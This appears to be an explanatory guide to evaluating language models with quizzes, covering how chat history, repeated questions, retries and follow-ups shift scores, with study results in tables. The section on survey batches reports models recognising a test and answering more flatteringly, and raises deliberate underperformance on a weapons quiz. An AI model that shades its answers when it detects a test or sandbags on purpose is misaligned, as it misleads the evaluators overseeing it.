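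Some evaluators prefer to compare two prompts at temperature zero because it removes random sampling. Some luck remains, because when two answers are almost equally likely, a new wording can switch the model's choice in either direction, as a new date did in the multiple-choice tests by Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues.

Comparing models at their defaults means that temperatures may differ, but setting one temperature wherever possible is often worse. Shefa and colleagues used 0.7 for every model that accepted it and the default for the rest, so only the older models ran at a temperature that nobody had recommended. Claude Opus 4.1, which accepts the setting, found 3% of the faults in every run, while Claude Opus 4.7, at its default, found between 13% and 50%. The researchers describe growing variability in newer Claude models, but the sampling settings changed along with the models. The older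 model also found so few faults that its results had little room to vary.

When a downloaded model gives one-letter answers, the evaluator can give partial credit without random draws by reading the model's probability for each correct letter and averaging these probabilities over the quiz. The planet question would add 0.67 points to the sum. Apart from small rounding effects, the average equals the mean accuracy from endless sampling at a temperature of 1. This works only if the model answers without reasoning first and puts nearly all its probability on the answer letters.

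Deterministic runs are most useful for finding faults. With sampling, a drop in the quiz score from 68 to 65 after a harness update could easily be luck. But if the evaluator runs a downloaded model with greedy decoding, on the same machine, with the same software and one question at a time, the old and new versions of the harness should produce identical text. If they don't, the evaluator can compare the saved inputs for the first question whose answer changed and look for a lost line break, a different template or an earlier message that should not be there.

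## Leaving earlier, different questions in the chat

Evaluators can also leave earlier messages in the input on purpose, as in a test of the homework app, which keeps the whole chat. Some send all their questions in one chat because that makes the harness easier to write, and may not realise that this changes the test.

### Four kinds of history

In the planet example, the model had answered C, A and A to the first three questions. Suppose the correct second answer was B. The harness could send the planet question in four ways.

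| Condition | Earlier answers in the input | What the score measures |
|---|---|---|
| Fresh session | None | How well the model answers each question on its own |
| Fixed correct history | C, B, A | How well it answers after worked examples |
| Own-answer history | C, A, A | How well it answers in a long chat that includes its own mistakes |
| Own answers with feedback | C (right), A (wrong, the answer was B), A (right) | How well it uses corrections |

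If models' own answers stay in the chat, each model answers later questions with a different history. By the end of the hypothetical 100-question quiz, a model that averages 65% has about 35 wrong answers in its chat, while a model that averages 40% has about 60. The gap between their scores then reflects both ability and the effect of the history. Histories also differ between runs of the same model, because random sampling changes which mistakes enter the chat.

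A fixed history avoids this problem because the harness writes the earlier answers and sends every model the same text. But it's less realistic, because a model that would have got 35 questions wrong is given a history in which all its answers are correct.

Feedback suits a test of a tutoring product or of an agent that finds out whether its actions worked. It also reveals answers, which makes later questions that rely on the same facts easier. Feedback may not cancel the effect of a mistake, however. *Contextual Drag* (2026) reports that leaving failed attempts in the input made reasoning models more likely to make similar errors, even when the attempts were labelled as wrong.

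An evaluator can also put all the questions in one message and ask for all the answers in one reply. *QSTN* (2025), a software package for giving questionnaires to language models, offers this as "battery" mode, alongside a new session for each question and one continuous chat. The model starts with no earlier replies in the chat, but each question can still affect the answers to the others.

### GPQA questions at the end of a long chat

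*Evaluating the Sensitivity of LLMs to Prior Context* (Hankache, Acheampong and colleagues, 2025) tested fixed histories on GPQA Diamond, the 198 PhD-level science questions from the Wharton tests. Each question came at the end of a conversation of about 4,000, 16,000, 32,000 or 64,000 tokens. The earlier messages were real chats between people and older chatbots, MMLU questions and answers on science and mathematics, or MMLU questions and answers on unrelated subjects such as law and history.

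In the MMLU conversations, the instructions on how to answer appeared either only in the first message or both there and just before the final question. The researchers ran each condition three times at a temperature of 0.5, changing the seed, the earlier messages and the order of the answer options each time. The table shows the percentage of correct answers with no history and with the longest histories.

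| Model | No history | Ordinary chat | Unrelated subjects, task at top only | Unrelated subjects, task repeated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 54.5 | 48.1 | 46.0 | 53.4 |
| GPT-4o | 52.4 | 45.8 | 35.5 | 51.0 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 47.6 | 42.1 | 12.8 | 43.8 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 45.1 | 39.2 | 20.5 | 41.6 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 41.2 | 38.4 | 19.0 | 36.2 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 36.5 | 35.2 | 31.5 | 34.5 |

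When the task was stated only at the top of the chat, Gemini Flash dropped from third place to last, and Claude Haiku rose from last to third. Earlier science questions lowered scores less than earlier questions on unrelated subjects. After science questions, Gemini Flash scored 34.0% with the task only at the top. With the task repeated, it scored 47.5%, almost the same as with no history.

Hankache and colleagues found three kinds of failure in the answers: the model chose the wrong option, chose the right one in a format the software could not read, or did not answer the question. Format failures were the main cause of the losses when the task was stated only at the top of the chat. This surprised the researchers, because every earlier answer in those chats was in the right format.

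The scores support this explanation. Guessing among four options would give 25%, and three of the six models scored less than that, so lost knowledge cannot account for the whole drop. Gemini Flash scored 12.8%. Even if all its readable answers were guesses, about half of its answers must have been unreadable or missing. If its readable answers were as accurate as before, the unreadable or missing share would be about 73%. The researchers did not publish a count, so the true share is unknown.

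Repeating the task recovered most of the loss. After unrelated subjects, scores were still 1 to 5 points lower, but three runs are too few to distinguish drops of that size from chance.

Length alone doesn't explain the results either. When the researchers filled the input with passages from *Moby-Dick* and *Frankenstein*, GPT-4o scored 52.0% at 64,000 tokens, about the same as with no extra text. Ordinary chats of the same length lowered its score by 6.6 points. The instructions came just before the question in both cases, so something about the chats lowered the score more than their length did.

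The system prompt stays at the top of the chat, so if the instruction "Answer with one letter" appears only there, each new question in the same chat is further from it. The GPQA questions averaged 270 tokens, so a hundred of them would put about 27,000 tokens between the instruction and the last question, well within the range that Hankache and colleagues tested.

*When History Helps and Hurts* (2026) provides newer evidence that repeating the task helps. It tested whether models that handle other media as well as text could apply a question from earlier in the chat to new material. Qwen3-Omni could recall the earlier question 96.8% of the time but answered correctly only 81.8% of the time. Restating the question raised its accuracy to 95.2% and raised Qwen3.8-Omni-Flash's from 84.1% to 96.4%. A model may therefore repeat an instruction correctly when asked and still fail to follow it.

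### Newer models reason less after an earlier question

The six models in the GPQA test date from 2024, and none is a reasoning model. *Reasoning Shift* (Rodionov, Garipov and Yakushev, 2026) reports a similar test of five newer reasoning models. Each model answered GPQA Diamond questions asked alone and the same questions asked after one unrelated problem in the same chat. The scores are averages of two runs.

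| Model | Asked alone | After one problem | Reduction in reasoning tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 89.6 | 88.7 | 74% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 85.1 | 83.8 | 62% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 84.1 | 78.5 | 63% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 81.6 | 73.2 | 58% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 78.3 | 72.5 | 58% |

The two smallest drops could easily be chance, but the other three are probably real. Each message repeated the instructions, so the drops cannot be due to the task description being too far back in the chat. The gap between Qwen and Gemma grew from 1.0 to 5.3 points, so even one earlier problem can distort a comparison between models.

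The models seem to stop checking their work sooner. On a set of mathematics problems, Qwen3-32B reached its first candidate answer after about the same amount of reasoning with or without an earlier problem, but with the earlier problem it wrote 21% less after that point. In another experiment, Rodionov and colleagues took nearly finished reasoning, cut off the last 64 tokens and let the model continue. The model finished within the next 64 tokens 21% of the time when the input contained only the problem, and 46% of the time when 16,000 tokens of Shakespeare came before it. Words such as "wait" and "alternatively" also became rarer with the added text.

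When gpt-oss-120b had a long unrelated text in its input, a prompt demanding maximum effort made it write 14% more reasoning, but its accuracy did not recover. It still wrote only about half as much reasoning as it did under the same prompt without the extra text.

Rodionov and colleagues measured their main scores after a single earlier problem, but a question in a 100-question quiz can follow as many as 99 others. Their results for a smaller model, a version of Olmo 3 7B, suggest that the losses can grow as the chat gets longer. The model solved 94.5% of the mathematics problems with no earlier chat, 92.2% after 16,000 tokens of unrelated chat and 89.1% after 32,000.

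Putting two problems in one message also lowered accuracy. On GPQA Diamond, the drop ranged from 0.2 points for Gemini 3 Flash to 14.3 points for gpt-oss-120b, so combining quiz questions to save money risks lowering scores.

### When the history contains mistakes

In the GPQA test by Hankache and colleagues, the histories contained the same supplied answers for every model. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) used a very simple task to study the effect of a model's own errors. Models received a dictionary that assigned a whole number from −99 to 99 to each of many short words. In each turn, the model received one word, looked up its number and added it to a running total.

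Accuracy per turn fell as the chat grew. Either the longer input or the larger number of mistakes in it could have caused this. To separate the two, the researchers replaced the model's earlier answers with artificial ones in the same format and chose what share of them would be wrong. They then measured accuracy at turn 100, counting an answer as correct if the model added the right number to the previous total, even if that total was wrong.

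With an error-free history, accuracy was lower at turn 100 than at the start, which is the effect of length. Accuracy fell further as the share of wrong answers in the history rose. Sinha and colleagues call this second effect self-conditioning. They suggest that it occurs because models learn to continue a text in a likely way, and a text full of mistakes is likely to continue with another mistake.

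Larger models stayed more accurate in long conversations but were no more resistant to earlier mistakes. Models with more than 200 billion parameters, such as DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2, were almost perfect at turn 100 after an error-free history, but got worse as the researchers added mistakes to it. Qwen3 models with reasoning turned on kept the same accuracy even when every earlier answer was wrong. Prompting non-reasoning models to work step by step did not have this effect, but removing older turns from the input helped them.

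Reasoning models may do better because their training rewards correct results, or because the software removes their earlier reasoning from the chat. The researchers could not tell which. The reasoning models they tested also did not refer back to earlier answers, although the task was to keep a running total.

It is uncertain how much of this carries over to a quiz. In the running-total task, each answer builds on the one before, while quiz questions are independent, so a wrong answer about planets should be less likely to cause an error on a chemistry question. *Contextual Drag* also found some harm in all kinds of reasoning models, though less in the most advanced ones, so reasoning probably reduces the risk without removing it.

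Models can copy their earlier behaviour as well as their errors. Şenol (2026), in *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning*, split 48 mathematics problems into several messages and sent them with or without the model's replies to the earlier parts. Keeping the replies lowered GPT-4o-mini's final success rate from 90% to 69%, and Mistral-7B's from 35% to 6%. Mistral correctly asked for more information in the early turns, but often kept asking after the last message had supplied everything. The experiment used parts of one problem rather than separate questions, but the same comparison is useful for a quiz. If accuracy recovers when the harness keeps the earlier questions but removes the model's replies, those replies probably contributed to the lower scores.

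### When earlier questions help

Earlier questions with correct answers can show a model what kind of answer the evaluator wants, and sometimes how to work it out. Evaluators often do this deliberately by placing a few worked examples before each question, which is called few-shot prompting. A score with no examples is a zero-shot score. Few-shot and zero-shot scores are different measurements, and a quiz in one chat mixes them because question 1 has no examples before it and question 100 has 99.

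Gupta, Sheth and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Task Interference*, compared helpful and unhelpful histories on older models. They asked multiple-choice questions on abstract algebra after six turns of either the same task or a different one, all answered correctly. The table gives the change in accuracy compared with asking the questions with no history.

| Earlier task | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Llama 2 7B | Mistral 7B |
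|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algebra questions | +16% | 0% | −1% | +33% |
| Summaries of news | −10% | −8% | −19% | −23% |
| Sentiment of film reviews | +2% | −9% | −13% | +12% |
| Questions about tweets | −14% | −8% | −12% | −8% |

Some of these figures are very uncertain, and GPT-3.5's drop after news summaries could be due to chance. But earlier questions from a different task usually lowered scores, while earlier questions from the same task raised them for two of the four models. When the final task was to judge film reviews, the changes were much smaller, between −5% and +3%.

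Gupta and colleagues also proposed a measure that needs no answer key. It takes the reply a model prefers in a fresh session and checks how much less likely that reply becomes after the history:

`sensitivity = average of ln(P(reply | question) / P(reply | history, question))`

Here P is a probability and ln is the natural logarithm. Suppose the model gives B a probability of 0.67 when the planet question comes alone and 0.50 after three other questions. The sensitivity is then ln(0.67/0.50), or about 0.29. A sensitivity of zero would mean the history made no difference.

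The measure works only when the evaluator can see the model's probabilities. It can also change when the wording changes but the answer does not. Llama 2's highest value came after other algebra questions, where its accuracy barely changed. Sensitivity to wording is less of a concern for one-letter answers, because there is little wording to change.

An evaluator who wants a few-shot score should choose a fixed number of examples from outside the quiz, check their answers and place the same examples before every question. The harness can still start a new session for each question. The report should state the number of examples, since a score with five examples isn't comparable with a score from a fresh session with none.

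### A series of questions can reveal a test

In *Large Language Models Show Human-like Social Desirability Biases in Survey Responses*, Salecha, Ireland and colleagues (2024) gave models a 100-item personality survey in batches of 1 to 20 questions, starting a new session for each batch. From just five questions, GPT-4, Claude 3 and Llama 3 identified the source as a personality survey more than 90% of the time.

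The answers also became more flattering as the batches grew. On a five-point scale, GPT-4's score for neuroticism fell from 2.87 with one question at a time to 2.02 with 20, while its scores for the four traits people tend to admire rose. Its scores moved by an average of 1.2 human standard deviations. Telling GPT-4 that it was taking a personality survey had about the same effect as giving it five questions at once, which suggests that recognising the survey caused at least part of the shift. Shuffling or rewording the questions made little difference.

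The models in the study are old, but the larger and more recent ones tended to shift more. *The Personality Trap* (2026) still lists these shifts as a concern for anyone who gives personality questionnaires to models.

A factual quiz leaves less room for such a shift, because a model cannot raise its score by choosing answers that make it look good. It could still try harder or answer badly on purpose, and deliberate wrong answers would matter for a quiz about weapons. Salecha and colleagues tested neither possibility. Asking each question in a fresh session removes only the clue of seeing many questions together, and a single question with four lettered options already looks like part of an exam.

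### One study with and without memory

Recognising a test is not the only way a series of questions can change the answers. The model can also compare the questions with one another. Marks and Vollberg (2026), in *The psychophysics of affect in large language models*, asked models to rate how winning or losing between £0.20 and £12 would feel, from −50 for very unhappy to +50 for very happy. They ran GPT-5 nano and Kimi K2.5 in three conditions: each amount alone, each amount after a list of the model's own earlier questions and answers, and all the amounts in one prompt. They then fitted a curve to the ratings:

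`strength of feeling = β × amount^ρ`

β sets the overall strength, and ρ shows how much the amount matters. Multiplying the money by ten multiplies the rating by ten if ρ is 1, but by only about 1.6 if ρ is 0.2. The researchers repeated the experiment with percentage gains and losses on shares.

| Value of ρ | Each alone | With earlier answers | All in one prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gambling | 0.16–0.20 | 0.34–0.56 | 0.87–0.98 |
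| Shares | 0.26–0.43 | 0.52–0.68 | 0.98–0.99 |

The same models and amounts therefore gave very different results. The models rated a small win almost as highly as a large one when asked about each amount alone, but spread their ratings out when other amounts were visible. None of the three results is correct, because the ratings have no answer key.

The condition with earlier answers also produced the most varied curves. Marks and Vollberg ran it 30 times per model, and some runs gave nearly straight lines while others jumped almost immediately to extreme ratings. Evaluators should expect this variation when a model sees its own earlier answers, since the answers it gives in each run become part of its later input.

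The models gave ratings and also chose between gambles and sure amounts. In the shares experiment, the researchers included only the ratings in the history, to prevent a model from habitually repeating its earlier choices. In the gambling experiment, they included the choices too. A report that mentions only "memory" would not show this difference.

The conditions aren't perfectly comparable, because adding earlier answers makes the input longer and putting everything in one prompt changes the format of the reply. Marks and Vollberg treat the condition with earlier answers as the better evidence that comparison matters, because the models still rated one amount at a time.

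History can also affect some models more than others. Hao (2026), in *Semantic Variability of LLM-Generated Replies Across LLMs*, had four OpenAI models reply to messages from real teamwork chats, 100 times with the earlier chat and 100 times without. The earlier chat made GPT-4o mini's replies less similar to one another, but not GPT-5.4's. Hao compared the meaning of replies and did not score them as right or wrong. Still, the result is a reason to think that the effect of a shared history may not cancel out when an evaluator compares two models.

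### Separating position from difficulty

Accuracy may fall during a quiz because the chat is growing or because the later questions are harder. If the 20 questions that the model never gets right were the last 20 in the invented quiz, accuracy would drop to zero after question 80, even if each question were asked in a fresh session.

*Persistent Retrieval for Conversational Agents* (2026) acknowledges this problem in its own test, which asked questions in a fixed order, both in conversations of up to 20 questions and in one long conversation. Şenol dealt with it by setting the difficulty of each turn in advance. In 100-turn chats about changing budgets and stock levels, accuracy fell from about 60% to 10% within 20 turns at the same difficulty. Harder questions therefore cannot explain the drop, but the questions depended on earlier turns, so the figures are weak evidence about ordinary quizzes.

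The evaluator can separate the effect of earlier questions from differences in question difficulty by shuffling the questions before every run. With ten runs of the invented quiz, positions 1 to 10 and positions 91 to 100 would each contain 100 trials on a random mix of questions. It also helps to run the quiz in fresh sessions and subtract each question's accuracy there from its result in the chat. Even if the history had no effect, chance would typically move the average difference in each group of ten positions about 2.7 points away from zero. Detecting a loss of two or three points would therefore take many more runs, especially since answers in one chat are not independent.

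### Running the quiz

Fresh sessions should be the default for any quiz that isn't meant to reproduce a real chat. They keep the comparison fair and are much cheaper. At 270 tokens per question, a 100-question run uses about 27,000 input tokens in fresh sessions and about 1.4 million in one chat, before counting the model's answers. Some providers charge less for text they have processed recently, which narrows the cost gap.

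The evaluator should check that each session is fresh by looking at the number of input tokens. In a fresh session, this number depends only on the current question. If it rises steadily from question 1 to question 100, the harness or the provider is keeping the chat history.

To test a long chat, the evaluator should choose one of the other three conditions and name it in the report. The evaluator should put the questions in a new random order for each run and use the same set of orders for every model. The instructions should be repeated before each question, unless the product being tested gives them only once. In that case, the evaluator can run both versions to measure how much lower the product scores without the repetition.

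The harness should save each question's position and mark each result as right, wrong or unreadable. Plotting all three by position shows what kind of problem the history causes. Suppose accuracy in the invented quiz falls from 65% in the first ten positions to 45% in the last ten. If unreadable answers rise from 0% to 20% over the same stretch, and many of them name the correct option in the saved text, much of the drop comes from failed answer extraction. If the share of unreadable answers stays flat and wrong answers rise instead, the history is affecting the answers themselves. Comparing reply lengths or reasoning token counts at early and late positions can then show whether the model is doing less work on the later questions.

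## Asking the same question again in the same conversation

When an evaluator repeats a question in the same chat, the model receives its first answer as part of the input. It may copy, defend or revise that answer, so the second answer is not an independent trial.

### Ten fresh sessions or ten requests in one chat

The model gets each of the 30 uncertain questions in the invented quiz right half the time. If an evaluator asks one of them in ten fresh sessions, the chance of ten right answers is 1 in 1,024. Suppose the evaluator instead asks it ten times in one chat. After the first answer, the model has a 90% chance each time of copying its previous answer, and otherwise it answers as it would in a fresh session. The probability that a right answer is followed by another is therefore 0.95 (0.9 plus half of 0.1). The chance of ten right answers is then 0.5 × 0.95^9, or about 32%, and the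 chance of ten wrong ones is the same.

| Score on the invented quiz | Ten fresh sessions | Ten requests in one chat |
|---|---|---|
| Mean accuracy | 65 | 65 |
| Right all ten times | 50 | 59 |
| Right at least once | 80 | 71 |

A model that copies its earlier answers looks consistent even when it is unsure. With copying, the answers to 63% of the uncertain questions are either all correct or all incorrect. Copying doesn't change the expected mean accuracy, but it makes the measured mean much less precise. Asking an uncertain question ten times in the same conversation gives about as much information as 1.4 trials in new conversations.

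Seeing earlier answers can also push a model away from them. *B-score* (2025) compares how often a model gives an answer in 30 separate sessions with how often it gives that answer over 30 turns of one chat:

`B-score = share in separate sessions − share in one chat`

If the model answered B to the planet question in 20 of 30 fresh sessions but only 12 of 30 turns in one chat, the B-score would be 0.27. The researchers interpret a high positive score as a sign of a bias that the model can correct once it sees its earlier answers. In a quiz, the share of right answers in one chat may therefore not match the model's accuracy in fresh sessions.

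A model may also keep an answer it would otherwise have changed. In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change of Mind in Large Language Models* (2025), a model received advice before it answered a second time. It changed its answer 33.2% of the time when its first answer was hidden and 17.2% when it was visible.

### Copying a wrong answer

In *Pigeonholing*, Nam, Chidambaram and colleagues (2026) measured copying by putting wrong answers into the chat. In one version, the user's message suggested the wrong answer. In the other, the chat contained one to ten earlier turns in which the model appeared to have given the same wrong answer to the same question, and nobody had corrected it. For multiple-choice questions, the researchers picked the wrong answer at random from the incorrect options.

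On six multiple-choice benchmarks, the performance of three small open-weight models fell by 10% to 42% after one wrong answer and by 24% to 62% after five. The accuracy of three larger models, GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, also fell on 43 spatial reasoning problems, by an average of 37% when the wrong answer appeared as the model's own and by 39% when the user suggested it.

The researchers then checked which wrong answers the models gave. GPQA Diamond has three wrong options per question, so a third of a model's errors would match the planted answer by chance, but the actual shares were much higher. The table also shows entropy, which measures how varied the answers were over 50 attempts. It is 0 if the model always picks the same letter and 2 if it picks all four equally often.

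| Model | Errors matching the planted one, after 2 turns | After 10 turns | Entropy with no history | After 2 turns | After 10 turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 70% | 99% | 0.86 | 0.46 | 0 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 67% | 90% | 0.58 | 0.09 | 0.03 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 64% | 77% | 1.16 | 1.00 | 0.48 |
| Qwen3 4B | 87% | 94% | 0.78 | 0.15 | 0.02 |

Nam and colleagues describe the fall in entropy as a rise in confidence. Entropy fell whether the planted answer was right or wrong, so an evaluator who sees ten identical answers in one chat cannot tell whether the model knows the answer.

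The models' accuracy on a question without the planted errors was a poor predictor of their accuracy with them. A model could therefore get a question wrong after seeing the errors even if it reliably got it right without them. In the invented quiz, the model would keep getting the 50 certain questions right in a chat that held only its own answers to them, since those are always right, but it might miss some if an evaluator wrote a wrong answer into the chat.

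These chats are a harder test than ordinary repetition because every earlier turn contained the same mistake. In ordinary repetition, a model that is right half the time would often start with a right answer and then copy it.

### Whether recognising the error helps

*Contextual Drag* tested whether checking an earlier answer before writing a new one protects reasoning models from its mistakes. Eleven models received a problem either alone or with one or two wrong solutions, and were told to verify each solution first. The researchers used only problems on which three strong open-weight models had produced both right and wrong answers, which left 132 of the 198 questions in GPQA Diamond. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for four of the models.

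| Model | Problem alone | One wrong solution | Two wrong solutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron 32B | 66.8 | 49.4 | 37.2 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 58.2 | 35.7 | 31.9 |
| Qwen3-32B | 57.6 | 34.2 | 23.3 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 47.0 | 16.9 | 13.2 |

The researchers tested GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro only on competition mathematics, where the losses were smaller. On 13 problems from the 2025 AIME, a US school competition, one wrong solution lowered GPT-5's accuracy from 87.5% to 81.7% and Gemini's from 94.2% to 90.4%. On some of the other problem sets, one or both models lost no accuracy.

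Even when the prompt labelled the solution as wrong, accuracy fell substantially on most of the tests, though not on MMLU's knowledge questions. The results were mixed when a model found the error by itself. The Nemotron models recovered much of their lost accuracy and sometimes did better than with the problem alone. But gpt-oss-20b, tested on ten AIME problems from 2024, scored 51.9% with the problem alone and 17.5% when also shown a wrong solution. It scored only 28.5% in the attempts where it correctly judged that solution to be wrong. This last figure probably overstates how well the model handles a wrong solution, because it leaves out the attempts in which the model missed the error.

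Experiments with a puzzle called the Game of 24 suggest why a rejected solution still affects later attempts. The player combines four numbers with basic arithmetic to make 24, so the researchers could compare the structure of two solutions step by step. After seeing a wrong attempt, models wrote solutions closer to it in structure than those they wrote without seeing it. They were reusing parts of the method, which checking only the final answer would not reveal.

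The same study compared two ways of using extra attempts. Accuracy declined from round to round when gpt-oss-20b repeatedly revised its previous solution, but rose when the model solved the problem from scratch each time and the researchers took the majority answer.

### Trying again or repairing the first attempt

Verma (2026), in *Try Again, Don't Look Back*, separated the benefit of trying again from the effect of seeing the previous attempt. The study tested three sizes of Qwen2.5-Coder, a code-writing model, on 378 short programming tasks. Each model attempted every task once with greedy decoding, then retried the ones it had failed up to eight times at a temperature of 0.8. The table shows the percentage of tasks solved by the end.

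| What the model saw on a retry | 1.5B | 3B | 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the original task | 74.9 | 77.8 | 82.0 |
| Its failed program and a notice that it was wrong | 68.8 | 70.9 | 80.2 |
| Its failed program and the test results | 68.8 | 73.5 | 81.0 |
| The same, with a request to explain the failure first | 68.8 | 74.3 | 82.8 |

Including the failed program in the retry lowered the smallest model's score by 6.1 points, or about 23 of the 164 tasks it had failed at first. Adding the test results to the notice made no measurable difference at any model size. Models repeated the failed program almost exactly in 33% to 68% of retries that included it, compared with 2% to 14% when they were given only the task.

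The smallest model solved 56.6% of tasks on its first attempt. The repair method, which retries with test results, added 12.2 percentage points. Retries without test results added 18.3 points and used about half as many output tokens.

Verma tested whether a longer prompt distracts a small model regardless of what the extra text contains, by placing two solved examples from other tasks before the question. None of the changes in accuracy was statistically significant, and any real effect was probably smaller than 3.5 points in either direction. Verma concludes that the harm comes from anchoring, where the model stays close to its failed attempt.

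The evidence for anchoring is good, though the similarity between successive programs supports it more directly than the comparison with solved examples does. The examples were present for one attempt at every task, whereas the failed programs were present for up to eight retries at the hardest tasks. The smallest model also scored 2.4 points lower with the examples, so length could still have a small effect.

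The penalty was smaller for models that did better on their first attempt. The weakest model tested, a DeepSeek-Coder model that initially solved 20% of tasks, lost 13.8 points. The 7B Qwen model lost 1.9 points, a drop that could easily be due to chance. A frontier model might lose nothing on tasks this easy.

### Questions that arrive in pieces

The best-known evidence that long chats lower scores comes from tasks that a user reveals bit by bit. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban, Hayashi and colleagues, 2025) split 600 tasks into small pieces. One task asks how long a boy needs to make 60 snowballs if he makes 20 an hour and 2 melt every 15 minutes. In the split version, the first message asks only how long until he is ready for the snowball fight, and later messages supply the numbers.

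Across 15 models, performance was 39% lower on average when the pieces of a task arrived over several messages than when the model received the original task at once. Putting all the reworded pieces into one message preserved 95% of the original performance, so the rewording explains little of the loss. Models often guessed the missing details, gave a full answer too early and then built on it.

Most of the loss came from inconsistency. For each task, the researchers ran ten conversations and measured the gap between the 90th and 10th percentiles of the scores. On average, this gap more than doubled when they gave the task in pieces. They then tested whether a lower temperature would narrow the gap, and also varied the temperature of the second model, which played the user.

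| How the task arrived | GPT-4o-mini, T = 1 | GPT-4o-mini, T = 0 | GPT-4o, T = 1 | GPT-4o, T = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original task in one message | 16.0 | 6.8 | 17.8 | 2.8 |
| All pieces in one message | 20.2 | 9.5 | 20.2 | 5.8 |
| Several messages, user at T = 1 | 49.8 | 51.0 | 41.0 | 31.8 |
| Several messages, user at T = 0 | 38.5 | 30.5 | 35.8 | 29.7 |

Setting the temperature to zero removed more than half of the gap with a single message, but a gap of about 30 points remained over several messages, even with both models at zero. Hosted models can still give different answers at temperature zero, and in a conversation, one changed word can change the user's next message.

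Quiz questions are normally complete and can be answered separately, so the model has no missing details to guess and the 39% figure should not be applied to them. Laban and colleagues found no loss on a translation task in which each message added two sentences, and suggest that performance holds up when a model can finish each part separately.

### Removing the model's own replies

If early guesses cause the trouble, removing the model's replies from the chat should help, as it did for GPT-4o-mini and Mistral-7B on Şenol's split mathematics problems. A third model, Llama 4 Scout, solved 85% of the problems with its replies in the chat and 96% without them, but this difference could be chance. Across all three models, a model solved a problem only without its replies in 34 cases and only with them in 5.

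In Şenol's 100-turn chats about budgets and stock levels, accuracy did not collapse to about 10% when the model received only the latest message and a correct summary of the current figures. It was 65% to 71% on turns 21 to 100. This does not show that the model's earlier replies caused the collapse, because replacing the history with a summary also shortened the input and gave the model correct totals.

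The long chats also show that agreement between replies is a poor sign of accuracy. At each turn, Şenol sampled three replies from GPT-4o-mini using the same chat history. Accuracy fell from 61% in the first five turns to 8% in turns 81 to 100, while the similarity of the three replies rose from 0.94 to 0.98 on a scale from 0 to 1. Sampling several answers at the end of one chat measures only how much answers vary after that particular history. To measure how much the whole procedure varies, an evaluator has to rerun the conversation from the beginning.

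Removing replies makes less difference in ordinary use. In *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?*, Huang, Choshen and colleagues (2026) used real conversations to compare answers written with the full history and with a shortened one. Replacing the earlier replies with one-sentence summaries often worked as well as keeping the full text, or better. Removing the replies altogether lowered quality modestly. About 36% of the later user messages needed no history, which helps explain why so little changed.

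Huang and colleagues also had another model check 729 turns for cases where GPT-5.2 had carried over something unsuitable from an earlier reply, such as a false fact or a line of code. It flagged 14% of them. For the 96 turns in the three most common categories, the researchers replaced the earlier replies with unrelated text of the same length, and the problem disappeared every time. Some of those turns might also have been free of the problem on a second attempt with the original replies, but chance or text length can't easily explain why it disappeared from all 96.

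The most recent test suggests that removing all of a model's earlier replies does little to restore its scores. In *What if LLMs Ate Their Words*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) ran split tasks on five models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Grok 4.5. Splitting the tasks lowered scores by 14 to 22 points out of 100. Replacing every earlier reply with the word "Acknowledged" raised the average by only 2.7 points, about a seventh of the loss. The gain was the same when the researchers repeated the word to match the length of the original replies.

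That small average combines large effects in both directions. Scores rose by 22 points on tasks that required calls to other software, and fell by 13 points on programming, where the earlier replies may have contained useful work. On tasks with a right or wrong result, the change turned 303 of 595 failures into successes and 195 of 1,329 successes into failures. Some of these reversals are probably due to chance. When Li and colleagues repeated 60 of their largest single-reply edits twice more at temperature zero, 17 did not have the same kind of effect in all three runs.

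### What "Are you sure?" measures

A follow-up question tests how a model responds to a challenge, because its wording may suggest that the answer was wrong, call for more care or point to something the model left out. Repeating the original question in a fresh session gives the model none of these cues.

*When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (Okumura, 2026) shows how much the wording of a follow-up can matter. Four models were asked for management advice based on business statistics that showed a correlation but could not establish a cause. GPT-5.5 gave a specific reason for doubt, such as a second change at the same firm, in 13% of its replies. After the follow-up "Please reconsider this judgment from the perspective of causal relationships", it did so in every reply. Gemini 3.1 Pro's rate rose from 7% to 73%.

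These models may not have needed a second attempt. In fresh sessions that asked for an academic examination "from the perspective of causal relationships", GPT-5.5 gave a specific reason for doubt every time and Gemini did so 92% of the time. Okumura did not test the original request for advice with the follow-up sentence added in a fresh session. That test would have shown how much of the improvement came from the sentence alone.

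An evaluator can separate these effects by changing what comes before the follow-up. For the planet question, whose correct answer is B, the conditions might be:

| Earlier turn | Final message | What the comparison shows |
|---|---|---|
| None | The question | How much answers vary by chance |
| None | The question and the follow-up text | The effect of the wording |
| The question and the model's answer, B | The question and the follow-up text | The added effect of seeing its own answer |
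| The question and a substituted answer, C | The question and the follow-up text | Whether it matters which answer the model sees |

The follow-up has to make sense without an earlier answer, so "Check your answer carefully before you give it" works better than "Are you sure?" *Knowledge After Collapse* (2026) used a similar design, with the request "Answer now from your own knowledge, disregarding any prior claims." It compared a fresh session with a chat that contained the model's earlier correct answer and with one that contained only the reply "I have noted the question." One of three models scored 19.6 points lower in accuracy when the chat contained its own correct answer than in a fresh session. With 46 cases and several comparisons, that could be chance, but it is a reason not to assume that a correct answer in the chat always helps.

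Replacing a model's earlier answer with a different one shows whether the model keeps whatever answer it appears to have given. In the advice experiment, showing a wrong answer raised the rate of changed answers from 8.8% to 74.5%, so the researchers argue that the model was not simply copying. The small models in the *Pigeonholing* tests often copied random wrong options, so an evaluator needs to check each model for copying.

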